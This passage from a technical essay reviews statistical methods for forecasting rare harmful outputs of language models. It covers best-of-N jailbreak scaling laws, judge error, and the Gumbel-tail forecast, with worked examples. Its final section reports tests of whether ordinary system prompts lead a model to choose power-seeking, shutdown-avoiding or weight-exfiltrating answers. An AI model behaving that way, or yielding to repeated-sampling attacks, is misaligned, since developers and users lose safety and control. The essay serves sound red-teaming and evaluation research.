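Researchers saw the power law in experiments before they could explain it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied correct answers rather than harmful ones, but the mathematics is the same. They drew up to 10,000 outputs per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct output. On competition mathematics problems, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model by 2024 standards, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

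For most models and tasks, they could describe coverage fairly well by

$$-\log(\text{coverage}) \approx a\,r^{-b}.$$

When coverage is near 1, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so this is nearly the same power law as before. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. The unsolved share fell elevenfold while attempts rose a hundredfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5. But the test had 128 problems, so the unsolved share at 10,000 attempts represents only two problems. The formula also fitted some cases badly, most visibly a set of formal proofs.

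Hughes and colleagues reported the same pattern later in 2024 for repeated attempts to get harmful answers. The puzzle, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out, is that every single problem should follow an exponential. They went back to the data from both experiments and found that every single problem did. They then proved what turns many exponentials into a power law. If the density of $p$ near zero behaves like $c\,p^{b-1}$ for some constants $c$ and $b > 0$, then for large $r$

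$$C(r) \approx \int_0^\infty c\,p^{b-1} e^{-pr}\,dp = c\,\Gamma(b)\,r^{-b}.$$

Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law in the clean share implies a power law in the density near zero. A uniform distribution of $p$ gives an exponent of 1. If no query has a $p$ below some positive floor, the clean share eventually falls exponentially instead of following a power law.

In the data of Hughes and colleagues, Llama 3 8B had looked like an anomaly because its clean share fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every one of the 159 harmful prompts had worked on this model within the sampling budget, so it lacked the cluster of near-zero success probabilities that would produce a power law. I find it hard to think of a better check on the explanation, because it predicts this exception.

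This is the density condition that gives a Weibull limit, applied to the smallest values of $p$ instead of the largest. The clean share therefore depends on a model's safest queries, while the worst-query risk depends on its riskiest ones.

To explain why so many queries have tiny probabilities, Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers of test sets deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about striking patterns. If so, the exponent reflects the test set as much as the model, and a developer who changed the queries would get a different exponent.

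### Forecasting from 100 outputs

If the distribution of $p$ determines the curve, a tester can estimate that distribution from a few outputs per query and calculate the rest of the curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, did this for 159 harmful requests. They made 100 attempts per request and forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

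The obvious method, which applies $1-(1-p)^{1000}$ with each request's observed failure rate as $p$, underestimates the risk for many requests that had no failures in 100 attempts. Their estimated $p$ is exactly zero, so the method predicts they will never fail, although many have a true $p$ of 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that the probabilities come from a Beta distribution. The number of failures in 100 attempts then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, and they choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make all 159 observed counts most likely. A request with no failures now counts as evidence that its $p$ is small, without forcing it to zero. Their preferred forecast starts from the clean share at 100 attempts and extends it with the fitted exponent:

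$$C(1000) \approx C(100)\left(\frac{100}{1000}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Across 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge, the Beta forecast had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case with GPT-4.1-mini, the observed success rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.6%. The Beta forecast was 89.4%, and the obvious method gave 77.2%.

That is a large improvement, but errors measured in percentage points can look small when most of the success rates are close to 100%. In one of the Llama-3.1-8B cases, the forecast was 96.4% and the observed rate was 98.7%. The forecast clean share was therefore 3.6% rather than 1.3%, almost three times too high, or about six requests instead of two. The forecast success rates were also too low in nine of the 12 cases, which understates the risk. All of these forecasts extrapolate only ten times beyond the data.

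In the formula Feng and colleagues use, a smaller fitted exponent $\alpha$ means that risk grows more slowly with more attempts. Halving the clean share takes twice as many attempts when $\alpha = 1$ and ten times as many when $\alpha = 0.3$. At one point, however, they write that a small $\alpha$ means risk grows rapidly, which contradicts their formula.

Longer forecasts depend on the distribution of $p$ very close to 0, about which a small test gives almost no information. A request with $p = 10^{-6}$ stays clean through 100 attempts 99.99% of the time, so a test of that size can rarely distinguish it from a request that can never fail. Under a Beta distribution, every request fails eventually. Feng and colleagues therefore also describe a version in which a fixed share of requests has $p = 0$, for instance because a filter blocks them, and the clean share levels off at that value. *Depth,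 Not Breadth* (2026) uses such a version for data in which some requests succeeded on nearly every draw and many others never succeeded in 100 draws.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow an exact power law and models the variation between requests as lognormal instead of Beta. A lognormal density falls to zero faster than any power of $p$ as $p$ approaches zero, so the clean share would eventually fall faster than any power law. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model borrowed from physics to derive a power law for weak attacks and an exponential for strong ones.

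Exponential decay at large $r$ is weak evidence for a separate regime, though. Any finite test set in which every request can fail has a smallest $p$, and the clean share must fall exponentially once $r$ is well above the inverse of that value. *Escaping Alignment* offers this finite-size effect as an explanation for the reported change from one law to the other.

### Ten thousand answers to 313 requests

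Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs for each of their 313 harmful requests instead of forecasting. Their automatic judge scored each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful output. The last column is a calculation about judge error, which the next subsection explains.

| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs | Left after allowing for false alarms |
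|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 11% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 0% |

The greedy column is barely enough to rank the last four models, because its percentages correspond to five, five, three and one harmful answers out of 313, and differences that small could easily be luck. Comparing the two columns also mixes two changes, since the second has more outputs and uses random sampling instead of greedy decoding.

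Which of two models gives harmful answers to more requests can depend on the number of samples. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request. On a subset of 100 requests, 100 samples per request produced harmful outputs for 17% of requests with Qwen and 11% with Llama. With 10,000 samples per request on the full set, Llama's percentage was ten points higher than Qwen's.

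Such crossings are easy to produce. Suppose model A has $p = 0.1$ on a tenth of its queries and zero on the rest, while model B has $p = 0.001$ on all of them. With one output per query, A fails on 1% of queries and B on 0.1%. With 1,000 outputs per query, A fails on 10% and B on 63%. Which model is safer depends on how often users will repeat a request, so testing one output per query isn't enough to determine it.

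### Judge errors at scale

Repetition gives the judge more chances to make mistakes, just as it gives the model more chances to fail. Let $f$ be the probability that the judge flags a harmless output, and suppose that it catches every harmful one. An output then escapes a flag with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$, and the share of queries with no flags after $r$ outputs is

$$(1-f)^r\,C(r).$$

With $f = 10^{-4}$ and $r = 10{,}000$, the first factor is 37%, so false alarms alone would flag 63% of queries.

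If every flag on Olmo's outputs was a false alarm, $f$ was about 2 in 100,000. The last column of the table uses this worst-case rate for the other models too. Most of the effect remains for both Llama models and for Qwen, but more than half of Phi-4's could disappear.

This calculation assumes that false alarms are equally common for every model, which would be wrong if Llama gives more borderline answers than Olmo. One Llama output that Angell and colleagues print offers "general steps" for making a fake passport but warns that this is illegal. Its score of 0.75 only just counts as harmful.

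Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges make mistakes, but they do not report an audit of the one they used. They also produce faster estimates by importance sampling, which draws outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them. These estimates rely on the same judge and would repeat its errors.

Auditing the false-alarm rate $f$ would take far more work than reading the flagged outputs. By the rule of three, showing that $f$ is below $10^{-5}$ would take about 300,000 hand-checked harmless outputs with no false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B had flags on about 230 requests, and one truly harmful output is enough to confirm each request.

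Other experiments give some idea of how much the choice of judge matters. Feng and colleagues used two judges, and for the same model and attack method, the success rates at 1,000 attempts were 97.6% with one and 88.0% with the other. The share with no successful attack was therefore five times as large with the second judge (12.0% versus 2.4%). *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* also compares judging methods and reports that searching outputs for refusal phrases gives higher success rates than asking a language model to judge.

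Brown and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind 105 correct final answers to school mathematics problems and found it sound in more than 90% of cases, even on problems that the model rarely solved. They also found that the answer key for one problem was wrong. In 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B never gave the key's wrong answer, but the smaller Llama-3-8B sometimes did, and the automatic check counted those mistakes as successes.

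## How is the riskiest query in deployment forecast from a small test?

The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues uses the riskiest queries in a test to estimate how quickly elicitation probabilities rise as queries get rarer, then extends that trend to the size of the deployment. Once a developer has the elicitation probabilities, the remaining calculations can be done in a spreadsheet.

### From probabilities to scores

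The first step is to measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query. Jones and colleagues tried three measures. The first is the probability that the model outputs one fixed harmful sentence. The second is the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the query and all the words before it. This probability is larger, but it applies only to attackers who can write the start of the model's reply. The third is the share of sampled outputs that contain the key word anywhere, which is closer to what a developer cares about but takes much more compute.

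Sampling also gives any query with no hits in 100 outputs an estimate of $p = 0$, which has no finite score on the scale described below. The method needs ten finite scores, so when fewer than ten queries had produced a hit after 100 outputs each, Jones and colleagues drew 500 per query instead. To save effort, they suggest no longer sampling from queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient estimator of small probabilities, whose results could be used as inputs to the forecast.

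The second step converts each probability to an elicitation score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

The inner part, $-\log p$, is 13.8 for a probability of one in a million, 6.9 for one in a thousand and 0.69 for one half, and it shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. The outer logarithm and minus sign turn this into a score that rises with risk, from minus infinity at $p = 0$ to plus infinity at $p = 1$.

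Adding a fixed amount to $\psi$ divides $-\log p$ by a fixed factor. An increase of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, halves $-\log p$, which replaces $p$ with its square root. Repeated increases of that size take a probability from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, then to 3.2%, 18% and 42%. The probability rises by large factors while it is small and levels off as it nears 1, so a straight-line forecast on this scale never exceeds 1.

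### Fitting and extending the line

Next, the developer ranks the $m$ scores from the highest down and estimates how rare each one is. The $i$-th highest score gets the survival estimate

$$\hat S_i = \frac{i}{m+1}.$$

This rule comes from the fact that, for any continuous distribution, the true survival probability at the highest of $m$ random draws averages exactly $1/(m+1)$, at the second highest $2/(m+1)$, and so on. Jones and colleagues do not state which rule they used. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred it from the points and the line in a published chart. For a test of 1,000 queries, using $i/m$ instead would change very little.

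The fourth step fits

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors in $\log S$ as small as possible. The slope $a$ is negative, since higher scores are rarer. The other scores in the test affect the line only by determining how many queries rank below the top ten.

The choice of ten scores is a compromise. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes the general trade-off. Using fewer scores makes the fit noisier, but using more brings in ordinary queries that may give little information about the tail.

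The last step is to find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives $-\log n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$, so

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The equation that Jones and colleagues print has $\log n - b$ in place of $\log n + b$. This is a slip, because it does not follow from the line above it, and Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct form. To turn the score back into a probability, one reverses the two logarithms:

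$$Q_p(n) = \exp\left(-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad -\log Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Since $a$ is negative, $-\log Q_p(n)$ falls as a power of $n$. Jones and colleagues mean this relation when they write that risk follows a power law; the probability $Q_p(n)$ itself does not follow one.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer tests 999 queries, so $m + 1$ is 1,000. The riskiest query has an elicitation probability of $10^{-3}$, the tenth riskiest has $10^{-6}$, and the eight between them lie exactly on the line through those two. The test would almost certainly show no failures, because the ten probabilities add up to little more than one in a thousand.

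| Query | Share of queries above this level | $-\log p$ | $\psi$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth highest in test | 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| Fifth highest in test | 1 in 200 | 11.2 | −2.42 | 0.0013% |
| Second highest in test | 1 in 500 | 8.5 | −2.14 | 0.02% |
| Highest in test | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| Forecast | 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 | −1.24 | 3.2% |
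| Forecast | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 | −0.55 | 18% |
| Forecast | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 42% |

The fit gives $a = -3.32$ and $b = -13.33$, so $-\log Q_p(n)$ is about $55.3\,n^{-0.301}$, which halves with each tenfold increase in $n$. No query in the test had more than a 0.1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, but the developer forecasts that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will elicit it about once in every six attempts.

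The forecast depends heavily on the choice of scale. A line through the same two points on a plot of $\log p$ against $\log n$ would raise $p$ a thousandfold with each tenfold increase in $n$. It would give a probability of 1 at 10,000 queries and an impossible 1,000 at 100,000. The error in the misprinted formula is also easy to spot, since it gives 99.5% at $n = 100$, where the test found one in a million.

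### How much luck affects the forecast

Even if the line is exactly right, the largest draw still varies by chance. At 100,000 queries, the forecast is 18%, and the largest draw has a median of 21%. Nine times in ten, it falls between $Q(n/3)$ and $Q(19.5n)$, which are about 9% and 49%.

The forecast also depends on which queries happen to be in the test. Suppose the riskiest query had an elicitation probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, with the other nine unchanged. If the original line describes the true distribution, a test of 999 queries will contain a query at least that risky 23% of the time. But refitting the line raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 18% to 54%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. Their method produces a single number with no range around it, and they list uncertainty estimates among future improvements.

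Two forecasters with the same scores can also get different answers by fitting the line differently. Jones and colleagues predict $\log S$ from the scores and then solve for the score. Schwarzer and Niekum say that predicting the scores from $\log S$ instead has theoretical advantages, which they did not test. The two methods give the same line only if the ten points lie exactly on a line; otherwise, the method of Jones and colleagues always gives the higher forecast beyond the test. In the example with the 1% query, their method gives 54% and the other gives 47%.

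Extreme-value statistics more usually fits the amounts by which the top scores exceed a threshold, for instance by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. With the tail index $\xi$ fixed at zero and the tenth score as the threshold, this approach gives 10% for the original example, where the ten points were perfectly straight. The Gumbel-tail method gave 18%, although both approaches assume the same kind of tail. Part of the gap comes from the $i/(m+1)$ rule, which tends to push forecasts upward.

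### Behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

The same line also gives the behaviour frequency. The developer converts the threshold $\tau$ to a score and reads off how rare that score is:

$$\Pr(p > \tau) = e^{\,a\psi_\tau + b}, \qquad \psi_\tau = -\log(-\log \tau).$$

In the example, about one query in 38,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, and one in 2.1 million has a probability above 50%. No query in the test came close to either threshold.

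Errors in the line affect these frequencies much more than the worst-query risk. The single lucky query that tripled the worst-query forecast for 100,000 queries also raises the forecast frequency above 50% by a factor of 26, from one in 2.1 million to one in 79,000. Because the line is steep, a small sideways shift changes its height a lot. Jones and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where moderate underestimates of the highest probabilities led to extreme underestimates of the behaviour frequency.

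Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk by simulating a deployment of $n$ queries. For each query, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 to set its rank among all possible queries. They take the query's elicitation probability from the fitted line if it ranks in the top $1/m$, and from the test data otherwise. They then calculate the chance that at least one query yields the behaviour when each gets one output.

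In the worked example, one can estimate the average aggregate risk without a simulation. If the queries outside the top ten contribute almost nothing, the average elicitation probability $q$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. The aggregate risk, $1-(1-q)^n$, is then about 14% for 10,000 queries and 77% for 100,000. Aggregate risk covers all traffic, but more than nine-tenths of $q$ comes from queries riskier than any in the test, so the forecast depends almost entirely on extending the line beyond the test data.

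### The log-normal baseline

To test whether the tail is worth modelling separately, Jones and colleagues compare the Gumbel-tail method with a simpler one, the log-normal baseline. This baseline fits a normal distribution to all $m$ elicitation scores, using their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its name comes from the equivalent assumption that $-\log p$ is lognormal. The forecast of the worst-query risk is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from the fitted normal distribution, converted back to a probability.

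The baseline uses every score, so one unusual query affects it less. But its mean and standard deviation mostly reflect ordinary queries. If the riskiest queries are risky because of something ordinary ones lack, such as a clever fictional setting, the spread of the ordinary scores is of little use for predicting theirs.

The two methods also differ in the shape of the tail. On a plot of the highest score against $\log n$, the Gumbel-tail forecast is a straight line, while the normal curve gradually flattens. Drawing a normal curve through the same two points as in the worked example, at one query in 100 and one in 1,000, isolates this difference. The curve reaches 2.0% at one in 10,000 and 9.3% at one in 100,000, compared with 3.2% and 18% on the straight line. Under the normal curve, one query in 107 million has an elicitation probability above 50%, which is about 50 times rarer than under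 the straight line.

In the experiments, the baseline, which didn't fit the top scores separately, underestimated the worst-query risk more often than the Gumbel-tail method did. This supports modelling the tail separately, but it doesn't show that the tail is straight, because the baseline could also have failed by fitting ordinary queries at the expense of rare ones.

### The analogy with training

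Jones and colleagues compare their forecasts to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. In summer, many lakes have a layer in which the temperature drops abruptly, and measurements above that layer give no sign of it. So a forecaster needs some reason to expect the pattern to continue, and Jones and colleagues offer two.

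The first is an analogy with the scaling laws of training. As developers train language models with more computing power or more text, the logarithm of the model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount used. The loss on a piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. For a fixed harmful sentence, $-\log p$ is exactly this loss. And trying $n$ queries and keeping the most successful one is a crude form of optimization, in which a larger $n$ resembles more training steps. That suggests

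$$-\log\left(-\log \max_{i \le n} p(x_i)\right) \approx c \log n + d$$

for some constants $c$ and $d$, which is a straight line in the elicitation score.

The analogy might be a reason to try this scale, but it provides no mechanism. Each training step builds on earlier improvements to the model, whereas independent queries don't build on one another, so the growth of their maximum depends only on how scores vary from query to query. If every query had the same elicitation probability, the maximum would not grow with more queries. Writing the queries differently could produce a different curve for the same model.

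The analogy is also weaker when the elicitation probability is the share of sampled outputs that contain a key word, because $-\log p$ is then not the loss on any particular text. Jones and colleagues still found that many of the highest quantiles, though not all, lay close to a straight line in that setting too. This finding supports the method better than the analogy does.

If the highest scores grew exactly linearly with $\log n$, the tail would be exponential and the maximum would have a Gumbel limit. Jones and colleagues draw this conclusion from an approximately linear relation, which is not quite enough to guarantee it. For example, the maximum of geometric counts also grows roughly in proportion to $\log n$ but has no limiting distribution.

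### What the limit theorem adds

The second reason is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Jones and colleagues start with scores that themselves follow a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$:

$$S(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right).$$

For large $x$, the inner exponential is a small number $\epsilon$, and $1 - e^{-\epsilon}$ is close to $\epsilon$. So $\log S(x)$ is close to $-(x-\mu)/\beta$, a straight line with $a = -1/\beta$ and $b = \mu/\beta$. In the top 1% of the distribution, the approximation is within about half a percent of the true survival probability, so the method's straight line would be very accurate for scores of this kind.

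The batch argument also covers scores that are not Gumbel but whose maximum tends to a Gumbel distribution. If the highest score in each of 100 batches of 1,000 queries follows a Gumbel distribution, the highest of all 100,000 follows the same distribution shifted up by $\beta \log 100$, so the highest score grows linearly in $\log n$.

This works if the batch maxima are exactly Gumbel, but the theorem guarantees only that their distribution approaches Gumbel as the batches grow. Combining $k$ batches raises their distribution function to the power $k$, which can multiply a small error by as much as $k$. For normal draws, the gap at 1,000 draws was about 1.5 percentage points. With 100 batches, the bound becomes 150 percentage points, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100. The theorem keeps the number of batches fixed while their size goes to infinity,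 but in a forecast the test fixes the batch size and the number of batches grows with the deployment.

A Gumbel limit therefore does not guarantee a straight tail, as Schwarzer and Niekum also point out. For example, the maximum of the log-normal baseline's normally distributed scores also has a Gumbel limit, even though their tail is not straight. The theorem is compatible with both methods that Jones and colleagues compare, so it can't be used to decide whether the forecast in the worked example should be 18% or 9.3%.

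The theorem also does not establish that the limit is Gumbel. Elicitation scores have no upper bound in general, so a power-law tail and a Fréchet limit are possible. A rising line forecasts that, in a large enough deployment, some query will have an elicitation probability arbitrarily close to 1. If a safeguard keeps every elicitation probability below, say, 20%, the scores do have an upper bound, and the line will eventually exceed it.

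Statisticians have studied this kind of extrapolation in other fields, with mixed conclusions. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* analyses an estimator that also assumes an exponential tail. The conditions under which its relative error vanishes differ across three groups of distributions with a Gumbel limit, so a Gumbel limit alone is not enough to predict how well the estimator will do. For some of these distributions, an estimator designed for power-law tails can have smaller errors. *On the extrapolation limits of extreme-value theory for risk management* finds that, for some distributions, extrapolation can be useful only over a very short range. De Valk and Cai, in *A high quantile estimator based on the log-generalized Weibull tail limit*, use a different assumption about the tail because the generalized Pareto distribution can lead to severe bias far beyond the data.

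Engelke and colleagues explain that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee there needs an extra assumption. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that the line stays straight all the way to the size of the deployment, but the test can check only a short part of it. In a test of $m$ queries, the ten highest scores run from about one query in $m/10$ to one in $m$, which is a factor of ten in rarity for any $m$. A forecast for a deployment 100 times larger than the test extends the line by two more factors of ten, twice the length the data cover.

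## How accurate were the first forecasts?

Checking whether the line stays straight beyond the test requires measuring far more queries than the forecast used. Jones and colleagues generated large pools of queries, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with much larger samples from the same pool. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which lack the later training that teaches a model to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. A smaller experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models all date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about the models people use now.

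### The misuse experiments

The main experiments concerned instructions for making or handling 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues discarded queries that already contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. For each remaining query, they calculated the probability that the model under test would output one fixed harmful sentence.

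The researchers then split each pool into as many separate test and deployment pairs as it could hold. The tests had between 100 and 1,000 queries, and the deployments had between 10,000 and 90,000. A pool of 100,000 queries holds only one pair when the deployment has 50,000 or more, so each of those deployment sizes has at most 76 forecasts per test size (19 substances times four models).

The main measure of accuracy is the log error, the number of orders of magnitude between the forecast and the actual worst-query risk. A forecast that is ten times too high or too low has a log error of 1. The average log error over all test and deployment sizes was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal baseline. The table averages the published errors over deployment sizes.

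| Queries in the test | Gumbel-tail: mean log error | As a factor | Log-normal: mean log error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | about 105 | 2.41 | about 260 |
| 200 | 1.70 | about 50 | 2.40 | about 250 |
| 500 | 1.63 | about 43 | 2.35 | about 220 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | about 22 | 2.33 | about 210 |

The Gumbel-tail method improves with a larger test, while the baseline hardly does. With 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000, the baseline was slightly better (2.10 against 2.15). The ten highest scores out of 100 are a tenth of the test, so they probably still include a lot of ordinary queries.

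Jones and colleagues also write that both methods get worse as deployments grow, but their averages for the Gumbel-tail method don't clearly show this. With 100 test queries, its error was 2.15 for deployments of 10,000 and 1.33 for deployments of 90,000. This may be because the discarding step left some substances with too few queries for the largest deployments, so the averages cover different substances.

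### A few very large misses

The mean log error was 1.7, a factor of about 50, but 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. That is because they would need a mean log error of 3.4 to bring the overall mean up to 1.7, even if every one of the 72% had been off by a full factor of ten. If the 72% had a mean log error of 0.5, the rest were off by a factor of almost 50,000 on average.

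The wording could also mean that the 72% refers only to the largest tests. In that case the same calculation, starting from a mean of 1.34, gives at least 2.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 160. In a summary for Anthropic, Jones and colleagues instead highlight that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. This figure covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, so it doesn't measure the method's overall accuracy.

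The reported mean absolute error, the average difference between the forecast and actual probabilities, was always below 0.02. This is weak evidence of accuracy because most of the probabilities were tiny, so forecasting zero every time would probably have scored well too.

Some of the log error comes from chance, which no forecaster could remove, and this part is larger when the probabilities are smaller. In the earlier worked example, $-\log p$ halves with each tenfold increase in $n$. With that tail, if the typical worst-query risk in a deployment is $10^{-10}$, the actual worst-query risk falls between about $10^{-14}$ and $10^{-4}$ nine times in ten. Even a forecaster who knew the curve perfectly would have a mean log error of about 2.5. If the typical value were 1%, the mean log error would be about 0.5.

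It is hard to say whether 1.7 is good on its own. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that perfect forecasts are impossible, but they do not estimate how much of their error is due to chance. The comparison with the baseline is more informative because both methods forecast the same deployments.

### Too high or too low

For safety, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time. The log-normal baseline did so 72% of the time, and its underestimates were often larger. Jones and colleagues compare both figures with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method.

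The Gumbel-tail method forecasts $Q(n)$, and even a perfect forecast of $Q(n)$ would be too low about 63% of the time, so the method tends to overestimate by more than a comparison with 50% suggests. The baseline forecasts the expected maximum score, which the actual maximum should exceed a little less than half the time, so its 72% rate of underestimates reflects a real bias.

The forecasts tended to be too high, but this doesn't provide a safety margin against large misses. About a third were still too low, and a developer can't tell from a single forecast whether it is one of them.

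### Frequencies and aggregate risk

The Gumbel-tail method had its clearest advantage in forecasting behaviour frequency. For these forecasts, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the key word instead of the probability of the whole sentence. They set thresholds from 10% to 90% and drew 1,000 random tests for each substance. They kept only cases in which a test of $m$ queries would contain, on average, less than one query above the threshold.

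The Gumbel-tail method's mean log error fell from 0.84 with 100 test queries to 0.76 with 1,000, or from a factor of about seven to about six. The baseline's error rose from 3.31 to 4.04, or from a factor of about 2,000 to about 11,000. The baseline did worse with more data because the cases were different. With the larger test, only rarer behaviours met the condition, and these are harder to forecast from ordinary queries.

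When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from all 1,000 tests, the Gumbel-tail method's error fell by half, to about 0.38 (off by a factor of 2.4), while the baseline barely improved. This suggests that much of the Gumbel-tail method's error came from which queries each test happened to include, whereas the baseline was wrong in the same direction almost every time. A developer can't get the same improvement in practice, because 1,000 tests of 1,000 queries each, drawn from a pool of 100,000, use practically the whole pool.

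For aggregate risk, the forecasts from 1,000 test queries had a mean log error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. The Gumbel-tail error grew only slightly with deployment size, from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000. The larger deployments are a weaker test than their size suggests, because Jones and colleagues filled them by drawing repeatedly from the same pool of at most 100,000 queries. They note that this slightly underestimates the true risk. No deployment could contain a query riskier than the worst in the pool, so the experiment couldn't test the fitted line beyond that point.

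### Forecasts from sampled answers

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead used the share of sampled outputs that contained the key word anywhere, so a refusal that mentioned the word would also count.

They first tried 100 queries per substance with 10 outputs each, and continued only if no query had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more. For the remaining substances, they used 10,000 queries with at least 100 outputs each. The tests had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployments 1,000 to 10,000. (A deployment of 10,000 would use up the whole pool and leave nothing for a separate test, so the description must be slightly wrong for the largest size.)

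The paper's main text gives a mean absolute log error of 0.172 for the worst-query risk, a factor of about 1.5, while its appendix gives 0.12. Both figures are far better than those in the main experiments, but the task was also easier. The forecasts extended at most 100 times beyond the test, and often much less, and the elicitation probabilities were large enough to show up in 100 samples.

The log-normal baseline didn't work for the many queries with no hits, so Jones and colleagues instead compared the forecasts with the highest elicitation probability in the test, which amounts to forecasting no growth. This no-growth baseline had a log error of 0.47, or a factor of 3, so the forecasts captured a good part of the growth.

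Some of that growth could be an artefact of sampling. Suppose that all 10,000 queries have a true elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and that each gets 100 outputs. By luck, the highest measured probability will be 6% or 7%. In a test of 100 queries, it would more likely be 4%. The measured maximum therefore rises with the number of queries even when the true one doesn't, so a forecast can correctly predict this rise even though the risk hasn't changed. The effect matters less when the highest probabilities are well above the rest, and sampling the top queries again would remove most of it.

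Jones and colleagues also looked at the cases that would worry a developer most, in which no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but some deployment query did. The forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of these cases. They don't report how often the forecast exceeded 0.5 when no deployment query did. Without that number, the 75% is difficult to judge, because a forecaster who always predicted a value above 0.5 would have scored 100%.

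For behaviour frequency, the mean log error was 0.76, about the same as in the main experiments. This suggests that the method's accuracy on frequencies did not depend on using a fixed sentence.

### Misaligned choices

The second group of experiments involved no attackers. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets its role. Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether some ordinary system prompt, out of very many, would lead the model to make a choice its developer would not want.

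The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts by combining 21 fields of work, such as sales and medicine, with 15 tones and several levels of detail. They then gave 107 questions, each with two possible answers, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One answer would increase the model's power in 41 of the questions, help it avoid being shut down in 33, and move its weights or other important information elsewhere in the other 33. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose that answer.

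| Worst-query risk | Gumbel-tail: absolute error | Log-normal: absolute error | Gumbel-tail: log error | Log-normal: log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Questions with no test value above 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Averages over sets of ten questions | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Anthropic's summary highlights the first row, where the Gumbel-tail method's absolute error is less than half the baseline's. The second row matters more because it excludes questions where some system prompt in the test already makes the model choose the unwanted answer most of the time. In those cases the developer knows about the problem and needs no forecast. The errors in this row are closer, at 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the baseline. For sets of ten questions, where Jones and colleagues combined the ten probabilities into one score per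 system prompt, the two methods were about equally good.

The Gumbel-tail method was again more accurate at forecasting behaviour frequency, with a mean log error of 1.05 against 4.10 for the other method. An error of 1.05 still means that a forecast is off by a factor of about 11. Jones and colleagues also caution that they used a small set of artificial questions and that a model's choices on them might not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

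### Choosing a query generator

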